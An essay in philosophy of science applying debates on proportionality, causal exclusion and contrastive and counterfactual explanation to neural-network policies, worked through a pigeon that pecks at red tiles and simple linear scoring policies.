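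This reply is harder to defend for neural networks. Nobody can write down the physics of the stock market, but anyone with a network's parameters can print every step of the calculation from the photograph to the beak. Woodward allows that a derivation may count as displayed even if no human can follow it, so he can't dismiss the printout for being too long. But the printout covers only this one photograph, and someone who wants to know about a slightly pinker tile has to run the network again. For an opaque policy, only a good description of the class would display the whole pattern.

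A different practical suggestion, which Franklin-Hall takes from John Campbell, is to prefer causes we can currently manipulate. We can change what a person does more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, which could explain why we cite their beliefs. For a network, this suggestion does not favour the class over the exact input, because an experimenter can change a single pixel at least as easily as the colour of a tile.

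How people understand causal claims is a question for psychology. Woodward cites 2005 work by Steven Sloman and David Lagnado, which showed that people readily connect a claim such as "red targets cause the pigeon to peck" with what would happen under interventions. This supports his view that such a claim conveys a pattern to those who understand it, but it does not test whether people prefer claims that say "red" to claims that say "scarlet".

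### The overshoot problem

If a wider description is better because it covers more cases, it is unclear why we should stop at red. Franklin-Hall supposes that Sophie would also have pecked if someone had given her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. This is realistic, because most events could have come about in several ways. "Red, or food, or a tickled chin, or a stimulated cerebellum" covers more of the situations in which she would peck than "red" does, so it is better than "red" for the same reason that "red" was better than "scarlet or cyan".

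An ecologist might explain a shortage of rabbits by an increase in foxes. A flood, hunters, rabbit influenza or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens would also have reduced their numbers. If a cause had to cover everything that would have had the same effect, the ecologist ought to say only that one of these things happened, which no scientist would accept as an explanation.

Franklin-Hall considers whether stability could prevent this. A causal relationship is stable if it would still hold under many changes in background conditions. Red makes Sophie peck only if there is light and the nerves from her eyes are intact. Food requires other conditions, perhaps enough moving air to carry the smell. The long list needs all these conditions, so it is less stable than red alone, which counts in red's favour.

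However, we can write the conditions into the list. It then reads "red with light and working nerves, or food with moving air", and so on, until it covers every complete situation in which Sophie would peck. The relationship between this list and pecking is as stable as possible, because no background conditions are left to fail. But it gives no information about what actually happened. Franklin-Hall compares it to the explanation Molière mocked, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "virtus dormitiva", or sleep-inducing power.

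Such a cause takes some ingenuity to construct for a pigeon, but a policy's generalisation class already provides one. The class is the complete list of inputs that move the beak, and because the policy responds only to its input, there are no background conditions to add. "The beak moved because the photograph was one that moves the beak" is therefore true of every photograph that moves it, and of every network anyone could train. The policies r − g − b and r − 2g − b both peck at scarlet, so the statement is true of both, and we can't use it to work out which one is installed or how it will respond to an orange tile. Yet the statement passes the one-to-one rule and describes the coarsest variable with determinate effects.

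The problem lies in how the class is described, not in the set of photographs. "Red tiles" and "tiles that make Sophie peck" refer to the same tiles, but only the first description lets us predict her behaviour, because we can tell whether a tile is red without showing it to her. So citing a policy's class explains its action only if somebody can describe the class without mentioning the policy's response. Proportionality sets the boundary of the cause but doesn't supply that description, and finding it is the hard part for an opaque policy.

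### Replies to overshoot

Woodward replies to Franklin-Hall that her list lumps together what should be separate variables. As Blanchard explains the point, an experimenter can tickle the pigeon whatever the colour of the tile, and tickling and colour cause pecking by different routes. If the pigeon were blindfolded, tickling would still make her peck, but a red tile would not. A single variable for the whole list leaves out both facts about how the causes are related.

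Blanchard also argues that, for an interventionist, an explanation of a single event should identify changes that would have prevented it. "The tile was red" implies that changing only the tile's colour, to blue, would have prevented the peck. The long list doesn't imply this, because it is compatible with someone having tickled the pigeon, in which case a blue tile would have made no difference. The list also suggests that stopping the tickling might have prevented the peck, when nobody was tickling her.

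We lose nothing of this kind by going from scarlet to red. Scarlet and crimson are alternatives, since a tile can't be both, so changing the tile to cyan removes every shade of red. Red and tickling are independent, so removing one doesn't affect the other. According to Blanchard, covering more alternatives makes an explanation better, but adding independent causes that weren't at work makes it worse. He can therefore broaden the explanation from scarlet to red without broadening it further to include tickling.

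His distinction is useful for policies whose inputs have parts that can vary independently. Suppose a chatbot refuses if the user asks about poisons or if a hidden system prompt forbids the topic. If only the user's question triggered the refusal, "one of the two conditions held" is a bad explanation, because someone relying on it might change a system prompt that had nothing to do with the refusal.

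But complete inputs are always alternatives to one another. A camera can't send a photograph of a red tile and a picture of static at the same moment. So by Blanchard's criterion, adding the static to the red tiles is like adding crimson to scarlet, and the best explanation cites the whole odd class. I think this is the right result for someone who wants to predict the network, but it means his defence of moderately abstract explanations doesn't guarantee that they will make sense to a human.

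Rubenstein's demand that causes be cohesive is aimed at this sort of class. The instances of a cohesive cause are sufficiently similar to each other. In *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, he considers balancing cohesion against proportionality instead of banning disjunctive causes, because some causes may really be disjunctive. One way to define cohesion is as convexity, which requires anything between two members of the class to be a member too. The class that the policy r − g − b responds to is convex in the space of colours. For example, the tile halfway between the scarlet and crimson tiles has values 0.93, 0.11 and 0.12. Its score of 0.70 is halfway between their scores of 0.86 and 0.54, so the beak moves for it too.

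The difficulty is saying what counts as similar. Things could count as similar if they share what David Lewis calls a natural property, one that marks a real division in nature, but Rubenstein describes a problem with this. Suppose a pigeon pecks at red things and yellow things, and physicists then discover that all and only red or yellow things reflect a special kind of photon, which the pigeon's eye can't distinguish from other kinds. "Red or yellow" would turn out to be a fairly natural property, but citing it would explain the pecking no better than before.

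For networks, whether a class is cohesive depends heavily on how similarity is measured. A class that contains both photographs and the static-like model metamers made from them may be perfectly cohesive if similarity means similar activity in the network's late layers, but it isn't cohesive at all if similarity means looking alike to people. Michael Strevens's version of the idea applies cohesion to the process that leads from cause to effect, which would favour measuring similarity by the network's activity. The cause would then be cohesive, but we still couldn't describe it in familiar words. Measuring similarity by how things look to people gives us familiar words, but they may pick out a class that the policy doesn't respond to.

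Cohesion also fails to rule out irrelevant details that never vary. Rubenstein compares "a red target" with "a red target together with the existence of black holes". Black holes exist in every situation we would consider, so the longer description matches the pecking just as well. Similarly, if a tester photographed every tile on a grey table, "a red tile on a grey table" would fit the results as well as "a red tile". The tester would need photographs with other backgrounds to find out whether the table matters.

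### Proportionality and control

*Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation* (Gebharter and Eronen, 2023) measures proportionality in bits, whereas the discussion so far has treated it as all-or-nothing or as a rough matter of degree. It also measures specificity, which is how precisely someone could control the effect by controlling the cause. In the standard example, DNA is a more specific cause of an organism's development than the cell's machinery for reading DNA. Changing a particular part of the DNA sequence leads to a distinct change in how the organism develops, while interfering with the machinery has broad effects.

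Write X for the cause and Y for the effect. H(Y) is the entropy of the effect, or how uncertain we are about it beforehand, and H(Y, X̂) is our uncertainty about the effect and the cause together. I(Y; X̂) is the number of bits that we learn about the effect from the value of the cause. The hat indicates that the value comes from an intervention, so a mere correlation doesn't count. The two measures are then

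proportionality = I(Y; X̂) / H(Y, X̂)

specificity = I(Y; X̂) / H(Y).

Proportionality is 1 only if the values of the cause and the effect correspond one to one, but specificity can be 1 even if several values of the cause produce the same effect.

One of Gebharter and Eronen's examples has four equally likely low-level states, which we can replace with scarlet, crimson, orange and cyan tiles. The policy r − 2g − b moves the beak only for scarlet and crimson. The human category "warm" includes those two and orange. The effect can be either the movement of the beak or the exact score, which differs for each tile.

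| Cause | Proportionality (beak) | Specificity (beak) | Proportionality (score) | Specificity (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tile | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generalisation class for the beak | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Warm or not | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The class is more proportional than the exact tile to the beak's movement, but less proportional to the score. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that we can't work out in advance which level is more proportional, because it depends on the facts of the case. "Warm", in the bottom row, has a badly placed boundary. It is wrong for only one tile in four, but it is less proportional to the beak's movement than the exact tile. Moving from the exact tile to a category is an improvement only if the category is close to the right one.

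List and Menzies have argued that high-level causes of high-level effects will nearly always be at least as proportional as the low-level states that realise them, because it usually makes no difference to the effect which low-level state is present. Gebharter and Eronen agree that this condition would be sufficient but doubt that it is often met. It already fails if one version of a mental state leads to another mental state with probability 0.70 and a different version does so with probability 0.69. It also fails when rewording a prompt slightly changes how often a model refuses. But the high-level cause can still be more proportional when the condition fails. In another of Gebharter and Eronen's examples, the low-level details matter and the high-level cause is still slightly more proportional, at 0.023 against 0.017.

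The exact tile scores 1.00 in both specificity columns, and no grouping of tiles could score higher. Once we know the exact tile, we also know its group, so learning the group can't add any information about the effect. The class can at most equal the exact input, as it does for the beak.

This bears on whether high-level causes are autonomous, which for Gebharter and Eronen means having causal powers somewhat independent of the low-level states that realise them. They conclude that proportionality is irrelevant to this question and that specificity is much more informative. A cause can be perfectly proportional and still give no control that its realisers don't already give. Someone who can choose only whether the tile is in the class can start or stop the beak, but someone who can choose every pixel can do that and also set the score.

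## Whether the exact input leaves the class any causal work

Someone who sets every pixel has thereby settled whether the photograph is in the class, so one may doubt that being in the class does anything of its own. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised this doubt about the mind. If the state of a woman's neurons is enough to make her arm rise, her intention to raise it seems to have nothing left to do. His exclusion argument carries over to a network:

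| Premise | About the woman | About the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact state of her neurons is enough to cause her arm to rise. | Given the parameters, the exact pixels are enough to cause the beak to move. |
| 2 | Her intention is not identical with that neural state, because other neural states could have realised it. | Being in the class is not identical with having exactly these pixels, because other photographs are in the class too. |
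| 3 | If one cause is enough for an event, nothing distinct from it also causes the event, unless the event has two independent causes. | The same. |
| 4 | Her arm's rising does not have two independent causes. | The beak's movement does not have two independent causes. |
| Conclusion | Her intention does not cause her arm to rise. | The photograph's being in the class does not cause the beak to move. |

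Two bullets that reach a man's heart at the same moment are independent causes of his death. Nobody thinks the pixels and the class are independent causes in this way, so premise 4 seems true. Premise 3 is the exclusion principle, which *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the claim that events cannot have more than one sufficient cause. Jäger (2021) notes in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* that Kim thought the principle true almost by definition.

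The principle needs an exception for causal chains, and Brad Weslake includes one in his chapter of Robertson and Wilson's *Levels of Explanation* (2024). The tile's colour affects the light that reaches the camera, the light causes the pixels to have their values, and the pixels cause the beak to move. The colour and the pixels can both be causes of the movement, because the colour leads to the pixels' values. The exception doesn't cover the class, because the photograph's being in the class comes neither before nor after its having these pixels.

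### Red and scarlet as competitors

Yablo rejects the exclusion principle for pairs such as red and scarlet. By that principle, the tile's being red did nothing to make Sophie peck, because its being scarlet was enough. But its exact shade of scarlet was also enough, so the principle implies that its being scarlet did nothing either. Both conclusions are hard to believe, because scarlet is just a way of being red. Philosophers call red a *determinable* and scarlet one of its *determinates*. Yablo holds that when a determinate causes an effect, its determinable can cause it too, and that neural states are related to mental states in much the same way.

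Each array of pixels in a generalisation class is likewise one way of being in that class. The comparison is weaker if the class contains both red tiles and pictures of static, since determinates of one determinable normally resemble each other in some respect. But even then the exact input and the class don't compete as causes, because having these pixels is enough to put a photograph in the class, whereas either bullet could have hit the man without the other.

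Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit concede more to Kim. In one of their examples, a conductor is annoyed because someone in the audience coughed. Fred's cough caused the annoyance, but "someone coughed" still explains it, because it ensures that there was some particular cough to cause it. They call this a *program explanation*, since a computer program similarly ensures that suitable events happen in the machine without itself moving any electrons. On this view, the photograph's being in the class ensures that it contains some array that moves the beak, but the array, not the class membership, causes the movement.

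Jackson and Pettit can accept all four premises and still hold that a property that does no causal work can explain something. On their account, citing the class can be informative because it tells us that the beak would have moved for other arrays too. But this concedes that the class is not a cause. Whether we have to concede that depends on what causation is. If a cause has to produce its effect by some kind of push, there may be room for only one. If a cause is whatever makes a difference under intervention, two difference-makers can both be causes, and there is no further fact about which one did the pushing.

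### Which level makes the difference

Christian List and Peter Menzies take causes to be difference-makers and conclude that the higher level sometimes excludes the lower. List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, argue that whether the exclusion principle holds varies from case to case. Their account has two conditions:

1. If the cause were present, the effect would be present.
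2. If the cause were absent, the effect would be absent.

Suppose you wave for a taxi. If you hadn't intended to, you wouldn't have waved. If you hadn't been in that exact neural state, you would have been in a slightly different one that also realised the intention, and you would still have waved. So the difference-maker was your intention, not the exact neural state. Likewise, if a flicker in the light had changed a few pixels, the photograph would probably still have been in the class and the beak would still have moved. In that case the exact array fails the second condition, and premise 1 is false if "cause" means difference-maker.

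This result holds only if the effect is *realisation-insensitive*, meaning that it doesn't depend on which realiser is present. In other cases both levels make a difference, and the exclusion principle is false. A generalisation class need not exclude its members' exact pixels, even though the beak moves for any member, because the second condition concerns what would have happened instead, and that depends on more than the policy.

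Jäger shows this with a box that contains one crimson disk and one blue disk. Scientists pull out a disk at random and get the crimson one, and Sophie pecks. Had the disk not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. Crimson therefore passes both conditions, and so does red. Similarly, if a test program picks at random from a folder of two photographs, one of a red tile and one of a blue tile, the exact array counts as a difference-maker. If the folder also contains a second photograph of a red tile, the exact array no longer counts, although the policy hasn't changed.

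The first condition has a different problem. On David Lewis's standard account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the situations most like the actual one in which A is true. No situation is more like the actual one than itself. So if the tile was in fact coloured and the beak in fact moved, "if the tile were coloured, the beak would move" is automatically true, and the first condition rules nothing out. List and Menzies avoid this by counting some other situations as just as close as the actual one. The verdict then depends on how many they include:

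| Situations that count as closest | Does being coloured make the difference? | Does being red? |
|---|---|---|
| Red tiles, with everything working | Yes | Yes |
| These, and green tiles | No | Yes |
| These, and cases where the motor jams | No | No |

Jäger makes the same point about the taxi and objects that nothing settles which row is right. Ordinary usage seems to favour Lewis. If Anna bets a dollar that the light would come on if she flicked the switch, and she flicks it and the light comes on, she has won. Her opponent can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the cable was brittle and the light might easily have stayed off. An experimenter could stipulate a range of situations for a network, but whether the class counts as a cause would then depend on that choice.

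Jäger's own account uses Yablo's two requirements, that a cause be required for its effect and enough to produce it. The beak would still have moved if the input had been any other member of the class, whatever else is in the folder, so the exact array was not required and did not cause the movement.

A surprising consequence is that Kim's exclusion principle is true, at least for difference-makers, but it rules out the exact array as a cause rather than the class. Suppose the class and the array both caused the movement. Then the class was enough for it, which by Jäger's definition means that nothing more specific was required. The array is more specific than the class, so it was not required and therefore was not a cause, which contradicts the supposition.

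The account has two drawbacks. Jäger accepts the first, which is that the full cause has to include everything else the movement required, such as power to the motor. The second is that, to avoid the overshoot problem, he has to disregard "badly disjunctive" properties, such as "red or with a worm attached" for a pigeon that also pecks at worms. He suggests counting a disjunction as bad if its parts are much more natural than the whole. For a network that responds to red tiles and some pictures of static, the cause is then the tile's appearance in the photograph if "red tile or static" is a bad disjunction, and the whole class if it isn't. The policy behaves the same way in both cases, so testing it couldn't show which is the cause.

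Difference-making doesn't answer every version of Kim's argument. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that the argument can be stated entirely in terms of sufficiency. Even if the exact pixels didn't make the difference, they were enough for the movement, and this may seem to leave the class no causal work. An answer has to explain why a sufficient cause doesn't exclude a property that it guarantees.

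### Changing the feature while keeping the pixels

Pixels make up a horizontal bar rather than cause it. Philosophers call this relation *constitution*, and their stock example is a statue and the clay it is made of. In *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism*, Tiehen takes inspiration from the view that physical realisers constitute mental states.

An intervention on a variable must affect the outcome only through that variable. Michael Baumgartner argued that no intervention can obey this rule when one variable guarantees another. Any swap that changes the class also changes the pixels. If the pixels are a separate cause of the beak's movement, the swap also affects the movement through them, so it isn't a proper intervention on the class. Without proper interventions, an interventionist can't call the class a cause.

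The obvious remedy would be to keep every pixel fixed and change only the class. With a fixed policy this is impossible in the way that it is impossible to reshape a statue while leaving every bit of clay where it is. Elliott Sober made the equivalent point about probabilities. To find out whether redness matters once we know the pixels, we would have to compare

P(beak moves | red, these pixels) with P(beak moves | not red, these pixels).

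If these pixels guarantee that the photograph is red, the condition in the second expression has probability zero. The second value is then undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Being unable to compare the two values is not evidence that redness makes no difference.

Weslake responds by amending the definition of an intervention. He requires that an experimenter could, at least in principle, set the variables in a causal model independently of one another. The pixels and the class therefore never appear in the same model, and an intervention on the class has to avoid other routes to the effect only in models that contain the class. Replacing a red photograph with one outside the class then counts as an intervention on the class. A tester still has to control for the grey table in the background, because it can be kept the same while the tile changes.

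Under the amended definition, some things associated with the pixels are still not causes. Suppose each image file has a name, such as "red-017", which the network never receives. Renaming the file changes neither the pixels nor what the beak does. The exclusion argument is right about the name, because the name can vary while the pixels stay the same. An experimenter can also keep the pixels fixed while altering an internal variable that the network computes from them, but that variable is an effect of the pixels rather than something they constitute.

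A follower of Kim could complain that Weslake has defined the problem away. Weslake replies that scientists don't in practice control for variables that guarantee the one they are studying, and that his rule follows from thinking of causes as what an ideal experiment would detect. He doesn't claim that these arguments are decisive, but they shift the burden of proof to defenders of Baumgartner's requirement, which calls for an experiment that nobody could describe consistently.

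Some human categories depend on more than the input. Suppose a chatbot receives the single word "Gift", which means a present in English and poison in German. If the user had the other language in mind but typed the same characters, the meaning would change and the chatbot's response wouldn't. The user could also change the meaning by typing a different word in the same language, and then the response may well change. By interventionist standards, this second case is enough to make the meaning a cause of the response.

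Weslake considers this kind of case a weakness in interventionism, because a pocket calculator fits the same pattern. What its symbols mean depends on its physical state and on how people interpret that state, and he denies that the meaning causes what appears on the display. Air also fits the pattern, since only its oxygen allows a match to light, yet the presence of air does seem to be a cause of the match's lighting. Interventionists have yet to explain why the two cases differ. A generalisation class avoids the problem because, for a given policy, the input alone determines whether it belongs to the class, but a category such as "a request about poison" may not avoid it.

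### Whether a learned model has causes at all

Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, thinks that strictly speaking nothing causes a network's output, though all these replies assume that something does. One of his reasons is that training fits a mathematical function to data, and people who ask for explanations want to know how this function behaves. Under the policy r − g − b, the scarlet tile's three numbers no more cause its score of 0.86 than 2 and 2 cause 4. His other reason is that a learned model is software, which he takes to be an abstract specification. Many machines can run the same program, and one may run it incorrectly, so the program can't be identical with the events in any one machine.

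If Buijsman is right, Kim's argument fails at premise 1, because no pixels cause any output, but the class doesn't cause one either. We could still explain the output, because it depends on the input. For example, we can say what the score would have been if g had been 1.00. Buijsman finds that changes to a model can satisfy Woodward's conditions for an intervention once we remove the word "cause" from them.

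The direction of explanation is harder to preserve. We explain the score by the input, not the input by the score, but the equation can be solved in either direction. If g is 0.14, b is 0 and the score is 0.86, then r must be 1.00. Some philosophers reply that many inputs usually give the same output, so a change in the output doesn't imply any particular change in the input. Following Marc Lange, Buijsman finds this reply insufficient. Existing software can calculate the nearest input that would have produced a chosen output, and that input is unique for a given measure of distance. His solution is that any machine running the model has to process the input before it reaches the output. This gives the explanation a direction, but one that comes from causation in the hardware.

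Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, similarly calls causal talk about networks "purely analogical", though he grants that the circuits contain real causal processes. He doubts that anyone could match these processes with the mathematical operations, partly because each run uses different physical components. This overstates the difficulty, since engineers design hardware so that particular voltages stand for particular numbers, and programmers routinely read those numbers from memory while a program is running. The variation between runs even supports the higher-level description. If the beak moves no matter which memory cells hold the numbers, its movement doesn't depend on how the numbers are physically stored.

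The non-causal view fits a mathematical function better than a physical machine. Light reaches the camera's sensor, the sensor sets voltages in memory, the processor changes other voltages, and a current drives the motor that moves the beak. The beak hits the tile at a particular time, and that event has causes. Suppose a faulty memory cell changes the stored value of r from 1.00 to 0.00. The machine computes −0.14 and the beak stays still, although the function still assigns 0.86 to the scarlet tile. To explain why the beak didn't move, we have to mention the fault. Buijsman allows for this when he says that the model and the machine agree only if there are no bugs or malfunctions. When the machine works, the function describes the pattern that its voltages follow, so it belongs in the causal explanation of the movement.

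When a policy acts in an environment, its outputs affect its later inputs. When a self-driving car brakes, for example, the car ahead appears smaller in the next photograph, and the policy may then release the brake. The function specifies an output for each photograph, but not which photograph will follow that output. That depends partly on the tyres and the road, so an explanation of how the car came to a smooth stop has to include causes outside the policy.

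Kim's exclusion argument also applies to the exact input once we treat the policy as a physical system. The voltages in the machine are enough to move the beak. The exact input is an array of numbers, and it is not identical with those voltages, because a different chip could store the same numbers differently. By the same four premises, the array causes nothing. The voltages are in turn distinct from the detailed arrangement of electrons that realises them, and if there is no lowest level, the argument leaves no causes anywhere, a worry Ned Block has raised against Kim. Anyone who uses the exclusion argument to deny that the class moves the beak must therefore also deny that the exact input does.

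## Explaining why an agent did one thing rather than another

The class and the exact input can both cause a peck, so there can be more than one true answer to why it happened. Which answer is useful depends on the question. "Why did Sophie peck at the scarlet tile?" might mean why Sophie did and the untrained pigeon beside her didn't, why she chose that tile over the blue one, or why she pecked instead of walking past. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a why-question comes with a *contrast class*, a set of alternatives of which only one happened. If another alternative happened too, the question rests on a mistake, and the right response is to correct that mistake.

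### The Difference Condition

When we ask why P happened rather than Q, P is the *fact* and Q is the *foil*. Lipton's *Making a Difference* takes up the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Both were causes of the same famine, and which one explains it depends on the foil.

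Lipton's Difference Condition, which he published in 1990, says that to explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a causal difference between P and not-Q. The difference has two parts:

- something that caused P
- the absence of any corresponding event from the history of not-Q.

In his standard example, Smith developed paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. Here P is Smith getting paresis and not-Q is Jones not getting it. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if only Smith had syphilis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis but doesn't explain why Smith got paresis and Jones didn't.

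In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) ask for a cause that is in P's history but absent from Q's. This drops the "not" from "not-Q", which is an easy mistake to make. Q never happened, so it has no history to search, whereas not-Q, such as Jones's staying free of paresis, does have one.

David Lewis proposed instead that the explanation must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. For example, he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton objects that this would still be true if Oxford had also invited him, but the Monash invitation would then not explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Similarly, suppose Sophie faces two equally red tiles and pecks at the left one. The left tile's redness would not have caused a peck at the right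 tile, so it counts as an explanation under Lewis's condition, but not under Lipton's, because the right tile is also red.

How the condition applies depends on what counts as a "corresponding" event, and Lipton admits that he has no full account of this. If the cause is the tile's being red, a crimson tile has something that corresponds to it, but if the cause is the tile's being scarlet, a crimson tile doesn't. So the problem of level comes up again in applying the condition, and the choice of foil has to settle it.

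### Same situation or two situations

The Difference Condition is easiest to apply when there are two actual cases to compare. Lipton points out that it is harder to apply when explaining why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, because there is only one actual case, in which the mercury rose.

The computer scientist Tim Miller restated contrastive explanation in terms of structural causal models, the kind of equations used earlier for the barometer and the storm. An explanation becomes a pair of values for the same variable or variables. If the foil is an alternative in the same situation, the pair has to meet these conditions:

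1. The actual value was among the causes of P.
2. Q did not happen.
3. The other value, under some hypothetical intervention, would have been among the causes of Q.
4. The two values differ.

If the contrast is with a different action in another situation, both actions happened, so nothing hypothetical is needed. The second value is the one that helped to cause the other action. In both versions, a full answer includes every difference that qualifies.

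For example, a simple driving policy keeps going if the road is clear. If there is an obstacle, it swerves when the next lane is free and brakes when that lane is occupied. The car has just braked.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did it brake rather than keep going? | There was an obstacle. |
| Why did it brake rather than swerve? | The next lane was occupied. |
| Why did it brake here when it swerved at the last junction? | The next lane was occupied here and free there. |

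The obstacle helped cause the braking, but it isn't part of the second answer because it would also have helped cause a swerve. The third answer cites the same variable as the second but requires different evidence. To check the second, an engineer has to rerun the policy with the lane empty. The third compares two actual drives, which may also have differed in light, speed and road wetness. Without the policy's equations, the engineer can't tell which of these differences mattered.

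### How the foil fixes the level

When Sophie pecks at a scarlet tile, the best answer to "Why did she peck rather than not?" is "because it was red", since only changing the tile to a colour other than red would have stopped her.

A single named foil is less decisive. "Why did she peck at the scarlet tile but not at the cyan one?" can be answered with either "because it was red" or "because it was scarlet", since the cyan tile is neither. A crimson tile, which is red but not scarlet, would separate the two answers. Franklin-Hall found the same problem in Woodward's early rule. "Rather than not" avoids it because its foil covers every way of not pecking.

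The question "Why does she peck at scarlet just as she does at crimson?" has no foil, and there is no difference to cite under the Difference Condition, because both tiles are in the same generalisation class. Asking why she pecks at scarlet *rather than* crimson is the kind of mistake van Fraassen described, because she pecks at both. The best reply is to say what the tiles have in common.

If we describe the effect in more detail, a difference between the tiles becomes relevant again. Under the policy r − g − b, the scarlet tile scores 0.86 and the crimson one 0.54. The scarlet tile scores 0.32 more because it has 0.14 more red and 0.24 less blue, which together add 0.38, but also 0.06 more green, which subtracts 0.06. Lipton leaves open what a contrastive explanation should include when there are several differences and some have opposite effects. For a policy this simple we can list all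 three differences with their sizes, but for a large network the list would be too long to read.

When an action is yes-or-no, a contrast between two inputs is true if they fall in different classes and mistaken if they fall in the same one. An experimenter can therefore use contrasts to locate the boundary between the classes. Scarlet gets a peck and cyan doesn't, so the experimenter tests the colour halfway between them. If it gets a peck, the experimenter moves a quarter of the line towards cyan, and if it doesn't, a quarter towards scarlet, then keeps testing and halving the step. Under the policy r − g − b, five tests show that the boundary is between 28% and 31% of the way to cyan. Under the rival policy r − 2g − b, it is at about 19%. The two policies give the same results for both end tiles but different results for a tile a quarter of the way along. Outlining a class takes many such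 lines, and the experimenter still has to choose where to draw them.

### Counterfactual explanations

Software can search for contrasts automatically. In a method that Wachter and colleagues published in 2018, a *counterfactual explanation* states how the input would have had to differ for the model to give some other output. The software looks for an altered input x′ that makes this quantity small:

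λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large if the model's output f(x′) is far from the desired output y′, and λ sets the weight of this term. The second term is the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′. This distance is the sum of the changes in each feature, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data.

*Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) gives the example of a bank's model that turns down Sara's loan application. She is 25, with an income of 60,000 and savings of 20,000. The model would have approved her if her income or her savings had been 4,000 higher, or if she had been six years younger. This suggests that her income, savings and age caused the refusal, and Baron asks whether such conclusions are reliable. He distinguishes a guarantee that everything a method reports is genuine causal information from a guarantee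 that it reports all the causes.

Baron applies Woodward's basic test for a cause. Sara's income counts as a cause because changing it alone reverses the decision. Many counterfactuals change several features at once. For instance, reversing the decision might require Sara both to earn more and to be married. He treats such a group of features as one variable, whose value is the combination of their values. The group is then a cause and each feature in it is part of a cause, so counterfactual explanations always give some causal information.

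They do not guarantee all of it, because the method reports only the nearest changes. The scarlet tile shows how this happens. Assume that the three colours typically vary by the same amount, so that the distance is just the size of the change:

| Change that stops the beak | Size needed under r − g − b | Size needed under r − 2g − b |
|---|---|---|
| Less red | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| More green | 0.86 | 0.36 |
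| More blue | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Under r − 2g − b, the nearest change is to add green, which makes the tile orange. A user who sees only that counterfactual may not realise that red and blue matter too. In Baron's more worrying example, a bank designs its measure of distance so that a change to an applicant's race always counts as larger than any other change. Race could then decide the outcome and never appear in an explanation. Even an honest bank may leave race out, because many methods report only changes the applicant could feasibly make.

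Baron therefore proposes giving people two lists: a complete list of causes for those who want to contest a decision, and a list of feasible changes for those who want a better result next time. He grants that nobody has shown the first list is practical to compute. Six input features form 63 possible groups, and a thousand pixels form more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

His definition of a part of a cause also needs tightening. It counts a feature as a part if changing it alone doesn't affect the output but changing it together with others does. If income matters and address doesn't, changing both still reverses the decision, so address would count. The complete list should include only groups in which every change is needed to reverse the decision. Restricting the search to the nearest input makes the method miss causes, but it also excludes irrelevant features, because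 undoing an unnecessary change would bring the input closer to the original and still leave the decision reversed.

### Tests for a contrastive explanation

Causal information can be genuine and still not help anyone understand a policy. Four tests separate the ways in which a contrastive explanation can fail:

1. The cited difference is real. The two inputs do differ in that respect, and the policy receives the information.
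2. Changing it yields the foil. With everything else fixed, the policy does Q, and not merely something other than P.
3. The changed input could occur where people use the policy.
4. The explanation lets a person predict new cases.

If the scarlet tile lay on a grey table and the cyan one on a wooden table, the difference between the tables would be real, but swapping them wouldn't stop a policy that ignores tables from pecking. Explaining the peck by the tables therefore passes the first test and fails the second. "Because it was scarlet, not cyan" passes the first three but does badly on the fourth, since it doesn't cover crimson tiles.

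A counterfactual can pass the third test even if the person could not make the change. Sara can't become 19, but a 19-year-old with the same finances could apply, so the counterfactual about her age passes. It gives Sara no useful advice, but it can help someone check whether the bank discriminates by age.

An adversarial pair, which is two inputs that look the same to people but lead to different actions, can pass the first two tests and fail the other two. Researchers reported in 2013 that they could make such pairs for image-recognition networks. A simple policy shows how this is possible. It receives a photograph as 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, multiplies each by either 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results to get a score. The beak moves if the score is above zero, and a photograph of the scarlet tile scores 0.86. If we lower every number that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raise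 every number that has a negative weight by 0.01, each change reduces the score by only 0.0001. Together, the 10,000 changes reduce it by 1.00 to −0.14, so the beak stays still.

The difference between the photographs does yield the foil, but both show a scarlet tile and no human category distinguishes them. People can therefore describe the difference only by listing thousands of tiny changes, which wouldn't help anyone predict what the policy does with a crimson tile. A camera is also very unlikely to produce the altered photograph, since all 10,000 changes have to go in the right direction. If each change went up or down at random, the score would typically shift by only about 0.01.

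Whether the pair fails the third test depends on who controls the input. If someone is trying to fool the policy, the altered photograph could well occur, and the pair is an important fact about where the class ends. In ordinary use, the pair is a poor explanation of the peck. Software that looks for the nearest input with a different output solves the same problem as an attacker, so for image networks it may return an adversarial pair unless it is restricted to realistic pictures.

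The fourth test is the hardest to pass. Many explanation methods fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, often with a single weight for each feature. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that such a model can be reliable near that input and misleading further away, much as Newtonian physics is accurate enough for everyday engineering but not for GPS satellites. They borrow an example from Miller about telling insects apart. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four wings will think it is a bee. If it has three wings, it is probably a bee that has lost one, but if it has two, it may be a fly. A single weight for "number of wings" can't capture this, because the first missing wing barely affects the classification while the second affects it a lot.

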